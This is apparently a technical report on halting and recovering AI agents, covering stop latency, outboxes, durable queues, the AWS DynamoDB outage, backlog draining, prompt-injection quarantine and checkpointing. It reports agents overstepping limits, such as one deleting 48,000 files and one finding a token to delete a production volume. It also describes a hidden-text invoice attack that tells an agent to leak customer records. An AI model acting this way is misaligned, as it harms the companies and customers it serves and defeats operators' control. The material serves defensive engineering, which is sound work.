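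Suppose an agent takes 2 actions a second, a monitor raises the alarm after 30 seconds, and the stop takes 10 seconds to spread. OpenAI's new procedures give staff half an hour to rule out a false alarm before they must pause a run, according to Fortune (2026). If the decision takes that full 1,800 seconds, the agent takes 2 × (30 + 1,800 + 10) = 3,680 actions, plus those in flight.

The decision accounts for 3,600 of these. Shortening it from thirty minutes to one would prevent 3,480 actions, whereas shortening the switch's response from ten seconds to one would prevent only 18. If people decide beforehand that software should pause the agent as soon as the alarm goes off, and investigate afterwards, the total falls to 80.

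Pausing at every alarm means pausing for false ones too. Suppose that only one alarm in twenty is real, and that in a real case every action does harm. If the system takes 3,600 actions in half an hour, waiting that long before pausing allows an average of 180 harmful actions per alarm. Pausing at once interrupts the system needlessly in nineteen cases out of twenty. If the actions are payments, most companies would probably accept the interruptions. A needless pause takes some time but doesn't lose the work done so far, which is a good reason to let software order a pause by itself even where only a person may order a shutdown.

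People can't decide quickly enough to halt faster systems. At Knight's average rate, a halt after ten seconds would have let through about 15,000 trades rather than 4 million. (The true figure would probably have been lower, because the failed repair later added more faulty servers.) Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that an AI agent with command-line access deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or nearly 480 a second. Even an automatic pause would have let it delete about 19,000 if detection took 30 seconds and propagation took 10.

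### Holding actions in an outbox

Another way to gain time is to delay the actions themselves with an outbox, a durable list of actions that an agent has requested but that have not yet gone out. The invoice agent, for example, could write each payment to the outbox and get back a note that the payment is waiting. A separate program, the only one with the bank credentials, would hold the payment for a set time or until a person approves it, then send it to the bank and record the bank's answer. In an emergency, the operator would stop this program, and every payment still in the outbox would stay there for someone to inspect and cancel.

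The formula gives the right length for the delay. In the example above, at most 1,840 seconds pass between the first bad action and the halt. If the outbox holds everything for longer than that, say 35 minutes, no bad action gets out, provided the monitor catches the problem. Someone will still have to separate the bad payments from the good ones.

Railway offers customers something similar, called staged changes. Customers can prepare and review a set of changes, which takes effect only when they confirm it. The 48-hour delay on deletions applies the same idea after Railway has accepted a command, by waiting before it destroys the data. Abdelwahab describes the principle as making "the destructive thing slow" and "the recoverable thing fast".

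This also suggests that payments, deletions and messages to outsiders should wait in the outbox, while reading, comparing and drafting go ahead at once. Delaying everything would make an agent useless, because it often needs the result of one step for the next. The invoice agent, for example, can't write a transaction number into the ledger until the bank has issued one. The sending program also needs its own record of what it has sent, or it could send the same payment again after a restart.

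Railway already had staged changes in April 2026, but they didn't help PocketOS because the agent's command went to an older part of the API that bypassed them. An outbox, too, works only if the agent can't bypass it. If the agent has, or can find, a credential that the bank accepts, it can pay without using the outbox.

### What only permissions can prevent

Stopping a system can limit harm that builds up over many actions and takes longer than the response. Knight's loss built up this way. No single trade mattered much, and stopping the router a minute earlier would have saved about $10 million on average. Mass emails, runaway cloud bills and slow database corruption are similar.

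A stop cannot limit harm that a single action completes before anyone notices. At PocketOS, one action did the damage. Even if the monitor had raised an alarm in one second and a person had pressed the switch in five, Railway's server would already have deleted the volume. The operator therefore has to identify the worst single action that the agent's permissions allow and, if the company could not tolerate the result, remove that permission before the agent starts work. If the token had only allowed the agent to manage domains, the server would have rejected the deletion request and returned an error.

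Permissions can also cap quantities. A cap of 50 deleted records a day limits the damage however slowly people respond, and a fifty-first attempt can also trigger an automatic pause. Knight's $2 million limit could have worked this way if the firm had connected it to the router and counted outstanding orders.

Delays help with some single actions. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) describes a 48-hour delay on deletions, so an agent can still order the deletion of a production database, but people now have two days to notice and undo it. A company can't undo the disclosure of a confidential file once an agent has sent it to an outsider, so it has to decide beforehand which files the agent may read and which addresses it may write to.

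## Queuing inputs: the Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Storing the requests that arrive during a pause is fairly easy, but releasing them can take much longer than the pause. In October 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business repaired a fault in 2 hours 37 minutes, then needed another 11 hours 25 minutes to get the company's server rental service back to normal. They spent much of that time dealing with work that had piled up.

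### A short fault and a long recovery

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the outage in its Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database, and find it through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into numerical addresses. One program plans which addresses to list for DynamoDB, and three others, called enactors, apply the plans independently of each other.

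On the night of 19 October, one enactor was running unusually late. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it applied the plan, a newer one was in force, and it overwrote that one. Another enactor then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry in the region. From 11:48 pm Pacific time, programs that looked up that entry could not connect. The automation couldn't repair the entry, so engineers restored it by hand at 2:25 am. A paused agent can make the first enactor's mistake if it checks that an invoice is unpaid before the pause and pays it afterwards without checking again.

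By then the trouble had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes with a check that needs DynamoDB. Servers that customers were already renting kept running, but the leases gradually expired, and EC2 can't start a new server on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

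A system can work at full speed and still complete nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software can renew 1,000 leases a minute and each attempt times out after five minutes. If it works on 20,000 leases at once, each takes 20 minutes, so they all time out. If it works in batches of 4,000 instead, it finishes each batch in four minutes and the whole job in 20.

The engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several fixes. At 4:14 am they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the management software, to empty their queues. This worked, but EC2 then had a backlog of network settings to send out, and new servers couldn't communicate properly until they received theirs.

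| Time, 19–20 October | What was happening | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 pm – 2:25 am | DynamoDB unreachable; engineers find and repair the fault | 2 h 37 min |
| 2:25 – 4:14 am | Lease renewals stuck; engineers try several fixes | 1 h 49 min |
| 4:14 – 5:28 am | Engineers limit new work and restart machines; the leases return | 1 h 14 min |
| 5:28 – 10:36 am | EC2 works through the delayed network settings | 5 h 8 min |
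| 10:36 am – 1:50 pm | Requests settle down; engineers gradually lift the limits from 11:23 | 3 h 14 min |

Some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, waited longer. Redshift had automatically requested replacements for servers whose credentials had expired, and these requests piled up while EC2 couldn't start new servers. AWS finished restoring the affected Redshift systems at 4:05 am on 21 October, almost 26 hours after it had repaired DynamoDB.

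Automatic safeguards also made the recovery harder. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, test their equipment and remove anything that fails. New servers without network settings failed some tests and passed others, so the system kept removing healthy equipment and putting it back. At 9:36 am engineers switched off part of this automation. OpenAI had a comparable setback on 23 July 2026. Its services had begun to recover from a network failure when an infrastructure provider's automatic defences against traffic floods disrupted them again, as OpenAI (2026) reported.

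### How a durable queue works

Amazon's Simple Queue Service (SQS) is a widely used durable queue. An agent that reads from such a queue handles each message in five steps.

1. Write: the queue stores the message, and only then sends the sender an acknowledgement. A sender that gets no acknowledgement should keep its copy and try again.
2. Deliver: the agent collects the message. The queue keeps it but hides it from other copies of the agent for a set time, by default 30 seconds.
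3. Process: the agent does the work.
4. Confirm: the agent, or the software around it, checks that the work succeeded and records the result.
5. Delete: the agent tells the queue to remove the message.

If the agent crashes before the last step, the hiding period runs out and the queue delivers the message again. AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout* calls this period the visibility timeout. A timeout that is too short causes repeats even without a crash. AWS's *Processing messages in a timely manner in Amazon SQS* gives an example in which a job takes ten seconds but the timeout is two, so a second program receives the message while the first is still working on it.

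A pause can cause the same problem. Suppose an operator freezes one copy of the invoice-paying agent while it is handling a message. The frozen copy can't delete the message or extend its timeout, so after 30 seconds another copy may collect the invoice and pay it. Software outside the agent can extend the timeout, but only to 12 hours after the message was first received, and many investigations last longer. The operator should therefore stop every copy from collecting messages and, before restarting anything, list the messages that frozen copies were holding.

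### What "exactly once" can mean

If the agent deletes each message before starting work, delivery is at-most-once, so no message gets processed twice but a crash can lose one. Deleting each message after finishing gives at-least-once delivery, which loses nothing but may repeat work. At-most-once is fine for temperature readings, where another will arrive in a minute. At-least-once is better for invoices, because a company would rather see a duplicate than miss one.

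A queue can't guarantee exactly-once delivery when processing a message affects the outside world. Suppose the agent pays an invoice and crashes before it deletes the message. The queue is then in the same state as if the agent had crashed before paying. Delivering the message again risks a second payment, and dropping it risks leaving the invoice unpaid.

AWS advertises "exactly-once processing" for its FIFO (first in, first out) queues. This means that the queue adds no duplicates of its own and keeps each message available until a program processes and deletes it. But Barking Iguana's *How to Stop SQS Duplicate Processing with Visibility Timeout* points out that the queue delivers a message again if the program doesn't delete it in time. To prevent a second payment, the bank has to recognise the repeat, for example by an idempotency key, a unique label that both requests carry.

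### Order, expiry and size

An ordinary SQS queue keeps messages only roughly in order, but a FIFO queue keeps strict order within groups that the sender defines. The invoice agent could use one group per supplier, so that a correction can't arrive before the invoice it corrects. However, one stuck message holds up everything behind it in its group. A long pause can also hold up other groups. According to AWS's *Avoid large message backlogs with the same message group ID*, SQS looks only at the first 120,000 messages in a FIFO queue to find groups it can deliver from. If messages from a few busy suppliers fill those places, new messages from everyone else have to wait.

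SQS deletes messages after four days by default, and AWS's *Amazon SQS message quotas* sets the maximum retention period at 14 days. With the default setting, SQS would delete the oldest requests during a week-long investigation, even though their senders had received an acknowledgement. Extending the retention period should be one of the first things an operator does after a pause begins.

A message can be at most 1 MiB, about a million characters of plain English text. Larger documents have to go into separate storage, with only a reference in the queue. A copy of the queue therefore leaves out these documents, which somebody could alter or delete during the pause.

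Some messages fail every time, perhaps because a damaged file crashes the program that reads it. After a set number of attempts, SQS can move such a message to a separate "dead-letter queue" for someone to examine. Barking Iguana suggests five attempts, and warns that the message keeps its original date when it moves. If both queues delete messages after four days, a message that failed for three days will be deleted after only one day in the dead-letter queue.

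None of this stops a backlog from growing. AWS's *Amazon SQS standard queue quotas* sets no limit on the number of messages waiting in a standard queue, so operators have to add back-pressure, slowing or refusing new work as the queue gets longer. AWS did this by hand during the outage by limiting incoming requests to EC2. It has since promised to base the limits in the system that sends out network settings on how much work is waiting.

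### How long a backlog takes to clear

The time needed to clear a backlog depends on how much capacity is left after handling new requests:

drain time = backlog / (capacity − arrival rate)

Suppose an AI service receives 50 requests a second, can handle 60, and pauses for two hours. The backlog is 50 × 7,200 = 360,000 requests. After the restart, new requests use 50 of the 60 requests per second the service can handle, which leaves 10 for the backlog. Clearing it takes 36,000 seconds, or 10 hours. If half of the queued requests have expired and the software drops them, clearing the rest takes 5 hours.

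The pause also delays people who send requests after it ends. Another 1.8 million requests arrive in those ten hours. If the software processes requests strictly in order, the first of these waits 100 minutes behind the whole backlog.

A little more capacity clears the backlog much sooner. It clears in 4 hours if the system can handle 75 requests a second instead of 60, and in 2 hours at 100 a second. At 55 a second, it takes 20 hours. In *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs*, published in the Amazon Builders' Library, the AWS engineer David Yanacek gives the rule of thumb that recovering from an hour-long outage takes double the normal capacity for another hour.

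AI agents already produce such backlogs. On 5 August 2026, a rate limit that GitHub had applied too broadly kept its Copilot coding agent from starting any new jobs for 52 minutes. GitHub's *Some Copilot Cloud Agent jobs not starting* (2026) reports that no jobs were lost and that the backlog was gone by 13:00 UTC, 66 minutes after the delay ended. If jobs arrived at a steady rate, clearing the backlog in that time required at least 1.8 times the capacity needed for new jobs alone. In April 2026, another rate-limiting fault raised the wait for a new session from the normal 15 to 40 seconds to 54 minutes, according to GitHub (2026).

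A system can spare new users a long wait by moving old messages into a second queue and processing them only when it has spare capacity. The Amazon Builders' Library article says customers usually prefer this because they want their fresh data first. In the example, new requests would get answers at once, but the backlog would still take ten hours to clear, and some old requests would wait at least that long. This works well for live data, but with invoices it could mean that older bills are paid late while new ones are paid on time.

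An agent may also have less capacity after an incident than before. Suppose 15 invoices arrive per hour. The invoice agent used to handle 30 an hour, but a manager now has to approve every payment and can approve only 12. The backlog grows by three invoices an hour. Waymo's remote assistants had the same problem during the San Francisco power cut.

### Releasing everything at once

A backlog can also be released too fast. On 4 March 2026, errors rose across several of OpenAI's models for about 30 minutes. OpenAI (2026) traced them to a circuit breaker, a safeguard that halts an automatic process, which had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computing power to models. During the pause, other software kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the circuit breaker was released, the changes all ran together and took several of the programs that run the models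 out of service at the same time. Engineers had to reassign the computing power by hand. OpenAI says it is adding safeguards so that queued actions can't run in large batches after a long pause.

Releasing the changes slowly would have reduced the disruption, but they would still have been out of date. It is better to delete them and calculate new ones from the current state. Emptying the lease queues at AWS was similarly acceptable because the machines were still there and the software could check again which ones needed a lease. An operator can't do this with requests from people, because software can't recreate a customer's email. It therefore helps to keep those requests in a separate queue from the start, so that the operator can empty the other queues without deleting any requests from people.

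### Requests that have gone stale

Some requests are easy to recognise as stale, such as a question about tonight's train that is read tomorrow, and the sender or the software can give them an expiry time. Anthropic's *Batch processing* describes a queue for AI requests that don't need an immediate answer. Most finish within an hour, and any still unfinished after 24 hours expire. When capacity for one model ran short in July 2025, Anthropic warned that batches were more likely to expire, according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025).

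A queued request is harder to handle when it is still worth answering but the situation has changed. An operator could leave this to the agent, which can look up the date. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works. They gave five models notes about an appointment, such as a medical check-up, with advice on how to prepare. Then they moved the clock to 30 or 120 days after the appointment and had the user ask how to plan the evening. The notes didn't say whether the user had gone to the appointment.

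Most of the models nearly always checked the date, but in 42 of the 92 answers given after such a check, the model still treated the appointment as upcoming. Sometimes it wrote in its reasoning that the date had passed, then told the user to prepare anyway. The models differed a lot. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the mistake in 20 of 24 answers and its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in none of 21, so the problem may disappear in newer models.

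There is also a cheap fix that doesn't depend on the model. When the software stated today's date, the date of the appointment and the fact that it had passed, the error fell from 73 to 0 in 123 matched cases. But more than half of the answers then used words associated with a completed appointment, although nobody had told the model that the user went. (That count includes cautious wording, so it overstates the problem.)

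An agent also has to judge which facts to look up again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 18 models matched people's judgments on this decision, using a score on which guessing gets 50%. Even with a time stamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. The time stamps mostly made models look things up more often, whether or not people thought it necessary. A general reminder to consider elapsed time hardly helped. These are older models, but for now it seems wise to let ordinary software do the comparison.

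For the invoice agent, the queue software could add a note to the supplier's reminder: "Received Monday, before the pause. Today is Thursday. A payment may have gone out on Monday; result unknown." The words "result unknown" are there to keep the agent from assuming that the payment went through or that it failed. The software can also require a new check of the bank's records before any payment that has waited longer than, say, an hour.

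### A second message during the pause

People who get no answer often write again. LangGraph, an agent framework from the company LangChain, has settings for this, but only in LangChain's deployment product, not in the open-source version. LangChain's *Double texting* describes four ways to treat a message that arrives while the agent is still handling an earlier one. LangChain designed them for a running agent, but the operator of a paused agent has the same options. Suppose the manager writes to the paused invoice agent: "Don't pay the €4,800 invoice, it's a duplicate."

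- Enqueue, the default, finishes the current task before starting on the new message. After the restart, the agent would pay the invoice and then read that it shouldn't have.
- Reject turns the message away. The manager at least finds out that it didn't get through, and can phone the bank.
- Interrupt stops the current task, keeps the progress made so far and adds the new message. The agent would read it before its next step. LangChain warns that developers may have to deal with tool calls that had started but not finished, and here the payment might be one of them.
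- Rollback discards the current task, including the original request, and starts again from the new message. Any payment that has already gone out stays out.

Rollback is also a poor choice after an incident because it deletes the earlier run completely from the software's database, according to LangChain's *Rollback Concurrent*. A user could erase the record that investigators need just by sending a second message, so the operator should disable rollback before users can reach the agent again.

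Interrupting seems best for corrections, and enqueuing for unrelated new tasks. But someone or something has to read the message to tell which it is, and the agent that would normally do that is paused. A cancel button that removes the waiting payment from the outbox without using the model is more reliable.

### The message that caused the incident

The queue may also contain the input that made the agent misbehave. Suppose an attacker sends a fake invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to forward customer records to an outside address. A monitor raises the alarm, and the operator kills the agent before it deletes the message from the queue. Because the queue uses at-least-once delivery, it delivers the message again when the visibility timeout runs out, and the next copy of the agent reads the same instructions.

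The operator needs a quarantine, meaning a separate queue that no agent reads from. A dead-letter queue is not much help here, because it collects messages that fail, and the attacker's message does what the attacker wanted. Amazon's method of moving old or excess messages aside would work with a different rule for what to move. The rule should cover the message the agent was handling when the trouble began, whatever else the agent had read in the same run, and any other messages from the same sender or with similar text. Investigators need an exact copy of each message, with its sender and arrival time, before anyone cleans or deletes it.

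The rest of the backlog then needs screening, since an attacker may have sent the message many times in different wording. No filter catches everything, and one that stops 95% of 40 malicious messages still lets two through, when one may be enough to mislead the agent again. The agent should therefore start on the backlog in a reduced mode, with its payments and emails held in the outbox. If the filter is itself an AI model, it should have no tools, because it has to read the same text that misled the agent.

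Screening also takes time. If the service in the earlier example can handle 60 requests a second but its filter can check only 55, the queue will take 20 hours to drain instead of 10.

### Refusing requests instead

To avoid these problems, an operator might prefer to turn requests away until the agent is back. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* warns that a system with a long queue can end up processing requests that senders have already abandoned. A sender who gets a clear refusal can use another service or ask a person. The operator has no backlog to clear or screen, and the service recovers faster.

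Accepting a request and then leaving it in the queue can be worse than refusing it. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Background mode requests stuck in 'queued' forever*, developers complained that their requests had been stuck for hours, 17 in one case, while OpenAI's status page showed no problem. They couldn't tell whether to wait, try again or switch to something else.

The main objection to refusing requests is that senders retry them. When GitHub's coding agent was rejecting nearly every request in March 2026, GitHub's *Issues with Copilot Coding Agent* (2026) recorded "significant retry amplification". The requests still queue, but in the senders' programs, where the operator can't count, sort or screen them. Refusing a request also doesn't remove the need behind it. A supplier whose email bounces still expects payment. Amazon's shop generally keeps accepting orders when a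 backlog builds up, and handles the most urgent ones first.

A system that refuses requests can also report the wrong reason. On 2 June 2026, a fault at OpenAI caused its systems to reject requests to Codex, its coding agent, with the error code for too many requests (OpenAI, 2026). Developers who saw the code could reasonably have looked for the fault in their own programs.

Refusing works best when the sender is waiting for the answer and can go elsewhere. Queuing is better for requests that will still matter when the agent returns, provided that the sender is told about the delay. A service that handles both can queue requests up to a limit and refuse the rest. The drain formula gives the limit, which is the spare capacity multiplied by the longest acceptable drain time. With 10 requests a second to spare and an hour to clear the backlog, the service can queue 36,000 requests. If requests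 arrive at 50 a second, it reaches that limit 12 minutes into the pause. From then on it should refuse new requests, say that the agent is paused, and give a time to try again.

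## Saving an agent's progress: checkpoints in LangGraph and similar systems

A queue keeps the requests that arrive during a pause, but not the agent's progress. Suppose the invoice agent is paused after it has matched an invoice to its purchase order and is waiting for the manager's approval. It will have to start over unless its software saved checkpoints as it worked. LangGraph's documentation describes in detail how to save them, including the parts that programmers can get wrong.

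### What LangGraph saves

In LangGraph, a developer describes an agent as a graph. Each node is a function, for example one that calls the model or runs a tool, and the nodes share data called the graph state. LangGraph runs the graph in supersteps. In each superstep it runs every node that is due, in parallel if there are several, and then saves a checkpoint. LangChain's *Checkpointers* gives the example of a graph in which node A runs first and node B second. A complete run leaves four checkpoints:

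1. an empty one, before the graph has taken in the input
2. one with the user's input, and A as the next node
3. one with A's output, and B as the next node
4. one with B's output, and nothing left to run.

Besides the graph state, a checkpoint contains the time, a step number, a link to the previous checkpoint, and any errors or unanswered questions. The checkpoints of one task share a thread ID, and the program needs that ID to find them again. LangGraph also stores each node's output as soon as the node finishes, so if one of three parallel nodes fails, only that one has to run again.

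The developer chooses where LangGraph stores checkpoints and when it writes them. Memory suits experiments, but checkpoints stored there are lost when the program ends. SQLite suits local work, and PostgreSQL suits production. In "sync" mode, LangGraph writes each checkpoint before the next step starts. In "async" mode, it writes during the next step, so a crash can lose the newest checkpoint. In "exit" mode, it writes only when the run ends, fails or stops to wait for a person. This is the fastest mode, but killing the process mid-run loses everything since the run began or last waited. An agent that may need a hard stop should therefore use "sync".

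LangChain keeps long-term memory, such as user preferences and shared facts, in "stores" outside the graph state, so checkpoints don't include it. If an attacker gets the invoice agent to save a false bank account for a supplier in a store, going back to an earlier checkpoint won't remove it.

### How an interrupt waits for a person

LangGraph's usual way to pause for an approval is the interrupt. LangChain's *Interrupts* describes how it works:

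1. The node calls a function named `interrupt()` with a question, such as "Pay €4,800 to this supplier?"
2. The function raises an exception, a signal that breaks off the node at that line.
3. LangGraph catches the exception, saves the graph state and passes the question to the program that started the run.
4. The run waits, with no time limit.
5. When the manager answers, the program starts the graph again with the answer and the same thread ID.
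6. LangGraph runs the interrupted node again from its first line. When the node reaches `interrupt()`, the function returns the manager's answer instead of stopping.

When a node resumes after an interrupt, it runs again from the beginning, which often surprises people. The checkpoint contains the graph state, but not the line the node had reached or its temporary variables, which are lost when the exception ends the function. The node therefore has to rerun everything before that line to reach it again. In a LangChain forum thread, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer asked whether this was a mistake in their code and was told that it's intentional: "it's the contract".

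If a node adds an "approval requested" entry to a log and then calls `interrupt()`, the log will contain two entries after the manager answers. If the node paid a supplier instead of adding the log entry, the supplier would be paid twice. LangChain advises putting such actions after the interrupt or in a separate node, or making them idempotent, meaning that repeating them changes nothing.

LangGraph matches answers to interrupts by their order, so if a node has several interrupts, it can apply an answer to the wrong question. Suppose a node has two interrupts. The first, "Is the supplier's new address correct?", appears only if the address on the invoice differs from the company's records. The second is "Pay €4,800?" The manager confirms the address, but a colleague updates the records before the node runs again. The node then skips the first question, and LangGraph applies the manager's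 "yes" to the payment. LangChain warns developers not to skip or reorder interrupts, but the software doesn't prevent it.

An interrupt also isn't an emergency stop, because it works only at the points where a developer has placed it.

### Rebuilding the state from a history

Temporal, a system for running long business processes, saves a history of events instead of a series of snapshots. This approach is called durable execution. The developer divides the program into a workflow, which contains the logic, and activities, which handle all interaction with outside systems, including calls to an AI model. Temporal records the result of every activity.

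If the machine crashes after three of five activities, Temporal has another machine run the workflow code from the beginning. When the code reaches each of the first three activities, Temporal returns the recorded result instead of running the activity again. The code then reaches the fourth activity with the same variables as before the crash and continues from there.

This works only if the workflow code takes the same path every time it runs. The code can't read the computer's clock, choose a random number or call a model directly, because the result might differ on the second run. If a developer changes the code while a workflow is paused, the new version may no longer match the old history, so the developer has to keep both versions working. An activity can run twice if a crash comes before Temporal records its result, so payments still need an idempotency key.

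LangGraph takes less work at the start, since its nodes can contain ordinary code, but the programmer has to find every action that a repeated node would carry out twice. Somebody also has to notice that a run has crashed and restart it with the right thread ID. Restate's *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* makes this point about checkpoint libraries in general: "A library cannot supervise itself. It dies together with the process." The argument is right, though Restate has an interest in making it because it sells a durable execution system.

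However, automatic recovery interferes with an emergency stop. Restate aims for the system to detect a failure and restart the work within milliseconds. If an operator kills a misbehaving agent's process, such a system may treat this as a crash and start the agent again on another machine. The operator has to stop the run in the durable execution system before killing the process.

### Three checkpoint scopes

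LangGraph's checkpoints leave out the files an agent has changed and the programs it has started, but other systems save more. Wu and colleagues, whose study made an agent pay twice, examined 12 systems and sorted them by whether they restore the framework's own data, the files in the agent's workspace, or the whole sandbox (the isolated computer environment where the agent works). The table shows the five systems they describe in detail.

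| System and scope | What it captures | When it saves | What it leaves out | Default limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph: framework | Messages, intermediate results, next steps | After every superstep | Files, running programs, long-term stores | None |
| CrewAI: framework | Task progress and outputs, agents' memory | After every completed task; developers can choose other events | Files, running programs | None, but developers can set a maximum |
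| Hermes: workspace | Project files | Before it writes a file or runs a command it recognises as destructive, once the user has switched checkpoints on | Running programs, files over 10 MB | 20 checkpoints per project, 500 MB in all |
| Cline: workspace | All files in the workspace, each version linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | Running programs, files elsewhere on the computer | None |
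| E2B: whole sandbox | Files and memory, including running programs | When the developer's code requests it | Everything outside the sandbox | None; snapshots remain until someone deletes them |

Hermes depends on recognising a dangerous command before it runs, which is often impossible. A command that starts a script looks the same whether the script prints a report or deletes a folder. Hermes also saves each folder at most once per conversation turn, so a second change in the same turn gets no checkpoint of its own. Its size limit excludes large files, which may be the hardest to replace, such as a 200 MB customer database.

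Hermes and Cline also handle the conversation differently. Restoring a Hermes checkpoint brings back the files and removes only the latest turn of the conversation, however old the checkpoint is. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. Either system can therefore leave an agent with old files and a conversation history that describes newer versions of them.

For the invoice agent, a LangGraph checkpoint would restore the comparison with the purchase order but not the half-written spreadsheet. Cline's method would restore any part of the spreadsheet already on disk. An E2B snapshot would also include the program that was still writing it.

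### What fuller snapshots cost

How much of an agent's state must be saved depends on its work. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), who describe a system called *Crab* for saving agents' sandboxes, measured this by replaying recorded runs and crashing each one at a random point. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, restoring only the conversation led to a correct result in 8% to 13% of cases, depending on the agent. Restoring the files as well raised this to between 28% and 42%, and adding the programs' memory raised it to 100%. On SWE-bench, where agents repair faults in software projects, restoring the conversation and files was enough in every case, because those agents rarely leave programs running that they need later.

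Saving everything after every turn, though, made the Terminal-Bench tasks take up to 3.78 times as long with 96 sandboxes on one machine. Nearly all of the delay comes from saving memory. A snapshot of the files took at most about 22 milliseconds, but saving 64 processes of 1 GB each at the same time took 47 seconds. An operator who pauses a whole fleet at once would probably face a similar wait before all the copies are complete.

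Crab avoids most of this work by observing, at the operating-system level, what each turn has changed. Up to 87% of turns changed nothing that needed saving. For the rest, Crab saves files or memory as needed while the agent waits for the model's next response, and holds that response back until the copy is complete. Even with one crash per task, tasks took at most 1.9% longer than without crashes or checkpoints.

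*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes snapshots faster to save and restore. It freezes the current layer of files and puts an empty layer on top to hold later changes, so restoring the files only requires switching layers. For memory, it makes a frozen duplicate of the agent's process, which shares memory with the original until one of them changes something. Saving took 10.83 milliseconds on average and restoring took 1.86, compared with 1,072 and 424.7 for a copy of E2B that the researchers ran on their own machines. Part of the gap arises because E2B saves an entire virtual machine, while DeltaBox leaves out files outside the task's folder.

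E2B's one second is short enough for a single pause. Speed matters more to an operator who wants a checkpoint after every action, so that a stop at any moment loses very little. Other operators save less often. The documentation for Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), shows a setting that saves every three turns. METR, which tests AI models, tells users of its Hawk platform to expect storage to grow with the number of runs, the number of snapshots per run and the size of the snapshots.

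In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do better work when they can return to an earlier point by themselves. On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 62.2% of cases when it could only continue, and in 87.8% when it could go back and keep a note of what had gone wrong. When the software rewound the conversation but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding, probably because the files no longer matched the agent's conversation.

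### Saving parts that belong together

A checkpoint with several parts is useful only if the parts are consistent with each other. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) explains what consistency means for programs that exchange messages.

Suppose a budget program holds €10,000 and a payments program holds nothing. The budget program transfers €4,800 to the payments program. If someone copies the budget program before the transfer and the payments program after it, the copies contain €10,000 and €4,800, which is €4,800 too much in total. The second copy shows that a message was received, but the first doesn't show that it was sent. A set of copies is a consistent cut if it shows the sending of every message that it shows as received.

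The opposite mistake is less serious. If the snapshot copies the budget program after it sends the money and the payments program before it receives it, the copies show €5,200 and €0. This cut is consistent because the missing €4,800 may still be in transit. But the snapshot has to include the transfer message, or a restore will lose that money.

Chandy and Lamport's method produces a consistent cut without stopping either program, provided that messages arrive in the order in which they were sent:

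1. The payments program saves its state, €0, and sends a marker to the budget program.
2. The budget program has meanwhile sent the €4,800. When the marker arrives, it saves its state, €5,200, and sends a marker back before sending anything else.
3. The payments program receives the €4,800 and then the marker. Because the money arrived after its own save but before the marker, it adds the money to the snapshot as a message in transit.

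The snapshot contains €5,200, €0 and €4,800 in transit, which adds up to the original €10,000.

Agent sandboxes can often use a simpler method. DeltaBox waits for the agent to finish an action, then captures files and memory before the next one starts. Crab sometimes restores the files and the agent from different turns, so it has to correct the mismatch. In one of its examples, an agent writes "a" to a file in one turn and adds "b" in the next. After a crash, Crab restores the newer file with an older copy of the agent, from before it added "b". If the agent continued from there, it would add "b" again and the file would contain "abb". Crab therefore uses the model's saved responses to bring the agent up to date without repeating its actions.

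No such method can include the bank's records, so a restored agent may still have no record of a payment that the bank has made. The next best option is to record external effects in a log that a rollback does not change. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes logging every irreversible tool call and, after a restore, having a model compare each new call with the log. If the new call repeats a logged payment, the software returns the earlier result without paying again.

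### Why a recovery checkpoint can be poor evidence

A checkpoint made for recovery can leave out evidence that investigators need. If an attacker gets the agent to download, run and delete a script within one turn, a snapshot at the end of the turn won't contain the script. Reading a confidential file may change nothing on the disk, so Crab could skip the checkpoint for that turn. Its log of the conversation with the model might still show what happened. AgentRewind leaves password files out of its snapshots, and when it restores a checkpoint, it deletes caches and build folders without having copied them.

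Some systems also delete old checkpoints. Hermes keeps 20 per project. If every turn changed a file and took 3.34 seconds, the median in Crab's tests, those 20 would cover little more than a minute. DeltaBox removes snapshots that its search for a solution can no longer return to, which may well include failed attempts that an investigator would want to see. METR sensibly suggests that old checkpoints expire automatically, but an operator should suspend any such rule as soon as an incident begins.

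LangGraph has no default limit on stored checkpoints, but it has commands to delete a whole thread or prune its history. Pruning can damage the checkpoints that remain. A newer option saves space by storing only the changes to a long conversation and rebuilding the full text from earlier checkpoints. According to LangChain, if one of those checkpoints is missing, the conversation comes back empty "silently, with no error". An investigator could mistake this for an agent that had received no messages.

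Editing is a smaller problem as long as people use LangGraph's own function, which adds a new checkpoint marked as an update and leaves the original unchanged. But the checkpoints are rows in an ordinary database, so anyone who can write to that database can change them directly. The table layout that LangChain recommends has no checksum or signature that would reveal the change. The agent may be able to do this too if it can find the database password, as the PocketOS agent found a token.

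An append-only log is better suited to preserving evidence. *L3M* (2026) describes a design for agents that extend their own software. Rewinding an agent in this design adds an entry to the log and erases nothing, so the abandoned steps remain readable. However, permanently removing a retired agent still deletes its inbox and part of its memory.

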